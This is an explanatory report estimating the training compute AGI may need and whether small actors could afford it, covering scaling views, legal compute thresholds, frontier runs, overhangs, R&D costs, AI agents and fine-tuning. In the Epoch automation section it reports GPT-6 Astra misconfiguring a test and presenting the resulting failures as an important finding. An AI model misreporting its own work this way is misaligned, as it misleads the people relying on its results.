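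Smooth progress doesn't show that the anchors are correct, since no one has built an AGI to test them against. On Karnofsky's interpretation, which seems the most defensible, an upper bound of 10^36 FLOP means that one compute-heavy method might work at that scale. It doesn't rule out a method that works at 10^24 FLOP. Excluding small actors would require a lower bound, which none of these estimates provides. The low estimates don't show that a small actor could succeed either, because they describe what might be enough for a method that nobody has found.

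### Smooth progress or a threshold

T only makes sense if there is a threshold for AGI, but ability may rise so gradually that any threshold is arbitrary. Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), points out that performance on many tests rises with the logarithm of a model's size. He thinks that a year after matching a sixth-grader, an AI would more likely match a seventh-grader than become the virtual Einstein people often expect.

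Barak still made a rough estimate for a system that could replace an above-average worker in many remote jobs. Based on test scores, the need to remember past work, and a loose comparison with the brain, he thought it might take 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model ten times the size costs about 100 times as much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he estimated a training cost of $50 billion to $5 trillion. The same scaling applied to GPT-3's training compute gives about 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or $6.5 billion to $650 billion at the standard conversion. He didn't think scale alone would be enough.

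*GATE* also describes a gradual rise. The share of economic tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a threshold, then grows with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do every task. With the default settings, growth starts at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP and ends at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. A developer with a tenth of the effective compute needed for full automation would still have a system that could do about 85% of tasks. If AI develops like this, a small actor might get most of the benefit of AGI, or do much of the harm, well before reaching it.

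Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a different view in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for the creatures going through it, but very quick by evolutionary standards. Industrialisation was quicker still, and other animals didn't have enough time to adapt to either change.

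The supplement's view is partly compatible with Barak's, because it accepts that the change from chimpanzee to human was continuous, but it argues that a small further gain in ability can have enormous consequences. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans went to the Moon. Part of the reason is that people build on what earlier generations learned, so the example doesn't show that three times as much compute would produce a similar leap in AI, or where on the FLOP scale such a leap might come. A steady rise in test scores so far is compatible with both views, since a threshold effect would appear only once models got close to the threshold.

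The supplement also describes how the first AGI could lower the threshold for everyone else. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which would soon allow a thousand smarter AIs to run. Soares and Yudkowsky think there is plenty of room for such improvements, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If the better algorithms leaked, T could fall within a small actor's budget much faster than past trends suggest.

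If training an AGI takes more computing power than running it, the chips used for training can also run many copies of the result. A small actor who spent $10 million on training over 90 days would be renting about 1,500 H100s. If the AGI needed 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed, those chips could run about 600 copies for as long as the actor kept paying the rent.

### Thresholds written into law

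Some laws also set thresholds for training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can reliably measure a model's dangers in advance. These thresholds are easy to mistake for estimates of how much compute AGI needs, but they were not set for that purpose.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the standard conversion | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
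| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10^24 | $2.1 million | The training run is forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $21 million | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $210 million | The law counts the model as a frontier model |

The EU's figure is meant to pick out models about as capable as the most advanced ones when lawmakers agreed on the Act in late 2023. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the figure.

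SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order on AI used the same threshold. Developers of frontier models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A small actor would not have to publish such a plan, even if someone gave it enough computing to exceed the threshold.

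MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, deliberately set its proposed cap far below the largest existing runs. It wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous, so the cap includes a wide safety margin. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise allow more capable models under the same cap every year.

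With $10 million, a small actor can afford 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost five times MIRI's cap, but less than half the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of California's. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 in two years, which is below the EU's threshold. None of the three thresholds includes inference after a model's release, although more inference can partly make up for less training.

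## Has enough compute for AGI already been used?

OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, takes this figure from the New York Times, and it is about fifty million times what OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. With runs this large, some people think that developers have already used enough compute for AGI. They may mean any of three things:

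- A large enough run has taken place, so some existing model is an AGI.
- Enough hardware exists, and only the method is missing. People often call this a compute overhang.
- A small actor can already afford enough compute.

Each claim could be true without the next. If GPT-6 Astra were an AGI, a large enough training run would have taken place, but no method would be missing. If AGI needed 10^25 FLOP and a method that nobody has found, the large developers would have had enough hardware for years, but a small actor still couldn't afford the $21 million run.

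### The largest known runs

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so most of the available figures are estimates by outsiders.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the standard conversion | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10^27 | $2.1 billion | New York Times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | $1.0 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10^26 | $630 million | A guess by Vladimir Nesov |
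| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under $210 million | Anthropic |

Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026. The last row comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less.

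backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the Anthropic figure includes post-training. Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training runs, replied that "most" leaves room for larger models such as Fable. He also warned that it is unclear what kind of FLOP Anthropic is counting. Older chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the standard conversion, so a run that used 8-bit numbers might cost half as much as the table suggests.

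### What the newest models can do

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had also helped solve long-standing open math problems before its release.

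The best models are now much better than a skilled human at some mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A model can make a huge number of attempts and a proof checker will reject the ones that fail, while most intellectual work has no such checker.

Research on AI is a broader test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if the estimate is accurate, humans still led about three-quarters of the work in a field where developers have tried especially hard to automate their own jobs.

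Epoch AI tried to automate some of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards Epoch uses for its employees. A score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for changes. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart.

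The models are improving quickly, though. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, but none met the standard for an employee.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, from architecture to data analysis, that an AI can complete at least as well as a paid professional. When the index began, the best AI could complete 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 could complete 15.8%, almost twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. The index includes some work that an AGI might not need to do, such as video, audio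 and 3D design.

### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the more modest claim that Astra was the automated research intern he had been waiting for. OpenAI published launch scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar interactive tasks.

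The team behind ARC-AGI-3 cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, though it called Astra's result a real step change in interactive reasoning. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, says that OpenAI tested Astra with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in the comparison worked under less favourable conditions. In *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Martindale (2026) judged that Astra still had many of the usual weaknesses of AI models.

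Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a position in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His definition does not cover most whole jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched 35 major works, built a website and checked its claims against sources. Mollick thinks this work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game, and some comments on poems ignored what Auden had written about those poems. Fable could fix each problem in minutes but did not detect any of them itself.

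Much of this disagreement is about the definition of AGI. People can accept all the results above and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because high test scores are enough for some, while others want an AI that can replace an employee. No public model has met the definition used here, which covers nearly all intellectual work.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition of AGI. Hong's team and Mollick both found that the models produce confident work without noticing serious faults in it. Someone who expects a few more months of training to fix this will think AGI is very close. Byrnes, who doubts that language models will ever become AGI, could see this failure as a sign that they lack something basic.

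Developers also have models that outsiders can't test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's own charts. The latest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2. A large enough training run might also have taken place without anyone recognising it. If an existing model became an AGI through more inference or better software for managing its work, its training compute would have been enough.

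### What people mean by an overhang

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't realised it. Once somebody realises it, the result is much more capable than everyone expected.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) reports that the author's friends, when asked, most often said the term means that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this meaning is useless, because very little hardware would be needed with good enough methods. It proposes instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger.

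A reader of the post defended a version of the more common meaning, in which an overhang exists if researchers are one or a few easily found insights away from training AGI with much less compute than the largest runs use. The same reader distinguished this from an overhang after AGI, which is how much more intelligence an AGI could get from the same hardware by improving its own algorithms.

These differences matter to a small actor. If the largest training runs could quickly become much bigger, only those who already have the hardware or the money would benefit. If there is an undiscovered method that needs little compute, almost anyone could benefit, as Byrnes expects.

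### Jones's argument and what followed

Jones wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, which had cost about $5 million in computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so any of them could afford a billion dollars for a model 100 times the size. He thought GPT-3 would trigger such projects, "with timelines measured in months". He believed existing technology budgets could support up to a thousandfold increase.

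He was right that the money was available. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and a run like GPT-6 Astra's costs over $2 billion at the standard conversion. But scaling up compute took much longer than months. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 in 2025 used about 1,600 times as much. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years and a thousandfold increase more than four.

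One commenter on Jones's post explained why the big companies weren't already spending the money. Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two main AI laboratories at the time, didn't believe that enlarging a model would be enough to reach AGI. OpenAI did, and the commenter thought its rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions" to copy it. Two years later, the same commenter said both laboratories had moved a long way towards scaling.

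Jones also listed several obstacles that might hold back larger runs. Some of them can now be checked against later runs:

| Possible obstacle in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling formulas might break down at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, three times GPT-3's compute | Llama 3 used over 40 times that much, after researchers had corrected the formulas |
| A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens | Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion |
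| Nobody had linked 500,000 V100 chips | The largest data centre now has the capacity of about 12 million V100s |
| Several hundredfold increases at once might use up Nvidia's supply | Growth took years, and on-demand H100s still sold out in early 2026 |

Chip supply was probably the most serious limit. By Jones's figures, GPT-3 needed chips worth 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, running for a year. GPT-6 Astra used about 3,200 times as much compute, which would have taken eight years' worth of those sales. Even if the V100s had run several times faster than he assumed, nobody could have bought enough of them in 2020. Companies could afford much larger runs than GPT-3's, but a run like Astra's wasn't possible until there were more and better chips.

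Prices also fell less than Jones thought possible. He estimated that GPT-3's computing cost about $1,000 for a day of work at 10^15 FLOP/s, and thought that cheap gaming cards set a floor of $25. Renters in 2026 pay $180 for the same amount of work at the standard conversion, about seven times his floor. The floor left out electricity and assumed that the cards always ran at top speed, so nobody was likely to reach it.

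Jones thought the crucial question was whether a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be obviously better than humans at a wide range of economic work. If it wasn't, he hoped progress would slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement. Grok 4 passed that size without replacing most workers, but spending and progress continued. By then, developers had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so later models weren't simply larger versions of GPT-3.

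### A larger overhang to come

Developers could already carry out much larger training runs than they do. At 40% of its peak speed, the largest data centre could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about 19 days, or do 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for more than 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

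Anthropic could also spend far more on a single run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about 2% of that. The leading developers also don't own most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

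Few of these chips are idle, however. They are used to answer customers' requests, run experiments or do other companies' work, and a developer that wanted them for one giant run would have to give up that work or outbid somebody else. The overhang is therefore smaller than it would be if all the chips were free. It would matter most if somebody found a much better method, because they would then have a strong reason to divert chips from other work.

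A pause could widen the gap. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If data centres kept growing during the pause, lifting the limit could allow a much larger jump in training compute than if there had been no pause. Anthropic has already postponed one large pre-training run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

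The first AGI could create another overhang, since the chips that trained it could run many copies of it. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the largest data centre could run 600,000. Memory might reduce that number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so if each copy needed its own terabyte of working memory, the same data centre could run about 120,000. A small actor with 1,500 H100s could run 120 copies instead of 600.

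### What a small actor could afford

The largest small-actor budget, $10 million, buys about 1/200 of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. A budget of $1 million buys about 1/2,000, and $10,000 buys about 1/200,000. Most of this year's Claude models were trained with at most 10^26 FLOP, and $10 million buys about a twentieth of that. Even if one of these models were an AGI, a small actor almost certainly couldn't afford to repeat its training, unless that model used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

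The Anthropic figure still means that a frontier training run would fit the $10 million budget sooner. If costs fall about 4.5-fold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fit in two years, and one of 10^27 FLOP in 3.6 years. If costs fall only 1.9-fold a year, the waits would be about 4.7 and eight years. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

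Pre-training seems to explain less of the recent progress than it once did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses and explaining why loss alone is a poor measure of ability. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's index of general ability:

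| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, were hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text but scored much higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of all but scored lower than o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical text-prediction losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

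A small actor might therefore not need the largest possible pre-training run. In terms of the compute threshold T(t, i), newer methods have lowered the training compute needed for a given ability. Part of this saving comes from using more compute at inference, which makes the models more expensive to use.

There are two reasons to doubt that a small actor could train a Claude-like model with less than 10^26 FLOP. First, Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and it keeps many of its methods secret. Second, its smaller models may have learned from larger ones. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 did, in which case its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

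On LessWrong, backslashN worried that the Anthropic figure could weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous training might soon fit on an unmonitored one. Nesov was less alarmed. He guesses that methods developed in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, which would still leave a model like Fable 5 needing 10^26 FLOP. Training it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. A government or a large company might hide a cluster of that size, but a small actor couldn't pay for one. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that laws for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead, which is only about twice what $10 million buys.

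Today's frontier runs also give little support to the highest estimates of how much compute AGI needs. Cotra's estimate for short-horizon training is about 140 times GPT-6 Astra's compute, even after it is lowered to account for six years of better methods. If Mollick is right that current models are almost AGI, AGI may well need less compute than that. But a model that is close to AGI in ability can still need far more compute to get there, if its last faults are much harder to remove than the earlier ones.

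A small actor could already afford to train AGI only if training took less than about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The main support for such a low figure comes from comparisons with the brain, including Byrnes's guess that a run would cost about $5,000. These comparisons all assume a method that nobody has found. If Byrnes is right about the cost, thousands of laboratories and hobbyists could have afforded such a run for years. None of them has succeeded, which is some evidence that the method is hard to find or that it needs more compute than he thinks.

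## What must a small actor pay for besides the final run, and what can it borrow?

The comparisons so far assume that a small actor spends its whole budget on one successful training run. A real developer also pays for experiments, staff, data and failed attempts, which usually cost several times as much as the run itself. But a small actor can download a model that someone else has trained and pay only for the changes it makes.

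### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cheap training run produced DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices the run at $2 per GPU-hour on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
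| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $6.8 million at the standard conversion. Even at $3 an hour, the GPU-hours in the table would cost $8.4 million, within a $10 million budget.

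The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its $5.6 million training cost excludes earlier research and all the experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many people nevertheless took it as the cost of creating the model. The figure covers only GPU time, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. A small actor can avoid that expense by renting chips, but it still has to work out what to train.

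### Experiments and staff

At OpenAI, experiments cost far more than final runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D), and another $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

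The estimate is rough because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to guess the size of each run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. These ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the high figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total.

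In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had published their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong. The last column applies each company's ratio to a small actor with $10 million to spend on computing.

| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Final run within a $10 million budget |
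|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $960,000 (4.6 × 10^23 FLOP) |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $1.2 million (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP) |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $2.3 million (1.1 × 10^24 FLOP) |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% if the company's main family of video models is left out. If DeepSeek's share was also between 9.6% and 22.6%, the R&D computing behind its $5.6 million run cost between $25 million and $58 million.

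By these ratios, a project costs four to ten times as much as its final run. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, the extra cost adds 1 to 1.6 years to each waiting time calculated earlier. If they fall only 1.9-fold a year, it adds 2.3 to 3.7 years.

A small actor might manage with fewer experiments, because it can copy what the leaders have found to work. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

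Developers must also pay salaries and other costs. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million on R&D computing, $48 million on staff and $38 million on inference, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of the year, including $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff. If final runs made up the same shares of R&D computing as in the table, they accounted for about 10% of all spending at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai.

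The leading AI companies spend far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It now spends its 2023 total every four days, though much of the money goes to serving customers.

### A start-up that trained from scratch

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, is much closer to a small actor. It had 30 staff and had raised just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat. Until 2025 it mostly adapted other developers' models, and 64 H100s were enough for that work. In early 2026 it released Trinity Large, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

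In a statement quoted by the newsletter Interconnects, Arcee said it spent $20 million on four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data and storage. VentureBeat instead attributes the full amount to Trinity Large's 33-day training run. The table compares the GPU time for three of the models with the cost that the 6ND rule and the standard conversion would predict. The parameter and token counts come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

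| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Chips and time | GPU time at $3 an hour | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 512 H200s, 30 days | $1.1 million | $125,000 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | 512 H200s, 45 days | $1.7 million | $375,000 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | $4.9 million | $2.8 million |

Each B300 averaged about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on Trinity Large, little more than half of what the standard conversion assumes for an older H100. Models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token tend to leave chips waiting for data, so they reduce FLOP more than they reduce cost. B300s also cost more than $3 an hour to rent. At the $6.10 an hour that Nebius charged in May 2026, the run would have cost $9.9 million. The final run therefore probably cost between a quarter and half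 of the $20 million.

Arcee used much of the remaining money to reduce the risk of failure. It built Trinity Mini mainly to test its methods before the big run, and took about two months to choose a design. It adopted Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, partly because the Chinese developer Moonshot had already trained a large model with it. The company wrote that it didn't "have infinite retries," so it left out two other new techniques to limit how many things could go wrong at once.

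Even so, the first attempts at Trinity Large were unstable. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of parameters, called experts. When some experts got too many tokens, the software corrected the router by a fixed amount. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that these corrections kept overshooting, so they made the corrections shrink as the load evened out. The final run then finished without a sudden jump in loss. Arcee also had help from the data company DatologyAI and from engineers at Prime Intellect. A lone hobbyist would find such help hard to arrange.

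Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that an early version of its model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. OpenAI's o3 had reached that score about a year earlier, so Arcee's project, which cost twice the largest small-actor budget, produced a model that trailed the frontier on this test.

### Hiring AI agents instead of people

AI agents could do some of the work that Arcee's staff did. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares agents with human experts on research tasks, prices the experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, 30 people working full-time for six months would cost about $3.6 million, so replacing all of them would save less than a fifth of Arcee's $20 million. Agents would help more if an actor can afford chips but can't recruit experienced researchers.

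AI agents are already good at some kinds of post-training. In *PostTrainBench*, from early 2026, agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve a small model. The best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. In *Athanor*, from October 2026, four agents worked for 104 hours on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They raised its score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of Alibaba's own post-trained version. They also matched Alibaba's version on a separate set of tests. GPU time and the agents' inference cost about $12,000 in total, so part of the improvement over *PostTrainBench* probably came from a much larger budget.

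*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each, worth $3,000 at the price used here. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra closed a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's own version across 12 tests, and the agent's inference cost $288. Using more computing didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000.

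*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer project, a competition to predict how suppressing a gene affects human cells. The agents ran 4,550 experiments over 34 days, and their final entry came 102nd out of 807 teams. The GPUs cost $4,040 and the agents' inference $3,663, about as much as 31 hours of an expert's time at *TasteVal*'s rate.

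The agents still relied on a human researcher. The competition scored only two practice entries a day, so the agents built their own scoring program, but its first version predicted the official score poorly. The researcher noticed something the agents had missed: one of the six parts of the official score had stayed at zero. Fixing this led to the largest gain of the month. The agents followed fixed rules after being told once, but the researcher had to keep telling them what to focus on. This took only a few short messages a day, and the $7,703 total doesn't include the researcher's pay.

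Other projects needed more supervision. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on new neural network designs for ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours, while a person watched it for one or two hours a day during active periods. The paper does not claim that this was cheaper than a human researcher.

A small actor that uses AI agents must also budget for the models that run them. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents tried to make language models run faster, a full set of 12 runs used $47.76 of GPU time. Model fees brought the total to $81.88 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost by far the most.

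Agents can therefore replace some of the skill a small actor lacks, especially where a program can score each attempt. *Athanor* found that the agents' main weakness was a lack of variety in their ideas, which matters more for someone looking for a new route to AGI than for someone combining known methods. None of these projects pre-trained a large language model. Even with agents, finding out whether a method works at 10^24 FLOP requires paying for large experiments. The leading developers can also run many more agents.

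### Adapting an open-weight model

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to start from an existing one. Fine-tuning continues the training of an open-weight model on new examples, such as solved programming problems. By the 6ND rule, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs $40 at the standard conversion.

Memory is often a bigger problem than arithmetic, but a method called LoRA avoids most of the extra numbers that ordinary training stores for each parameter. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, which contains 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Those two tables contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original.

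Small corrections also make it practical to charge for fine-tuning by usage, because many customers can share one copy of the original model, with only their corrections differing. With Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines, customers write the training program on an ordinary computer, and the calculations run on the company's chips. Customers pay for the tokens they process, which suits short, irregular jobs like fine-tuning.

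A project costs more than its final run because people need several attempts and must prepare good training examples. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft from the AI company Hugging Face, puts the computing cost of fine-tuning at around $10,000, compared with around $10 million for training from scratch. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 also cost $10,000 in GPU time, so a hobbyist could afford to repeat that stage.

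Someone else still has to pay for pre-training, the expensive stage. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on as much text as Qwen3-8B, pre-training it would cost about $1.8 million at the standard conversion. The agents in *Athanor* spent less than 1% of that on fine-tuning, which produced most of the final test score. But they only brought the model level with Alibaba's own version, and a 4-billion-parameter model remains far less capable than the best large ones, so the result doesn't mean that fine-tuning can add every ability cheaply.

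Running a large open-weight model also costs money. Hugging Face's draft estimates that renting machines for Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 costs $29,000 a month, or $6,500 if the user compresses the model. A compressed model with up to 32 billion parameters can run for about $500 a month.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A small actor can also use distillation to copy abilities from a model whose parameters it can't download. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had (Denain and Wu).

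Neither company has published what this cost, so these figures are rough estimates. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and MiniMax paid $25 per million tokens, the price that Hugging Face's draft gives for Claude Opus, the answers would have cost $325,000. Training a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token on all 13 billion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $1,600. The stronger model's answers would cost about 200 times as much as training on them. That cost would rise with longer answers and fall if a cheaper model wrote them.

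An actor with $1 million can afford this, but it depends on the leader allowing it or failing to notice. A company that sells access can forbid customers to train competing models and close the accounts of those who try. Detecting a copy afterwards is hard. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

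### How far behind the open models are

A small actor who borrows a model usually gets one that is months behind the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several measurements of the delay.

| What Epoch AI compared | Delay behind the frontier | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| General ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
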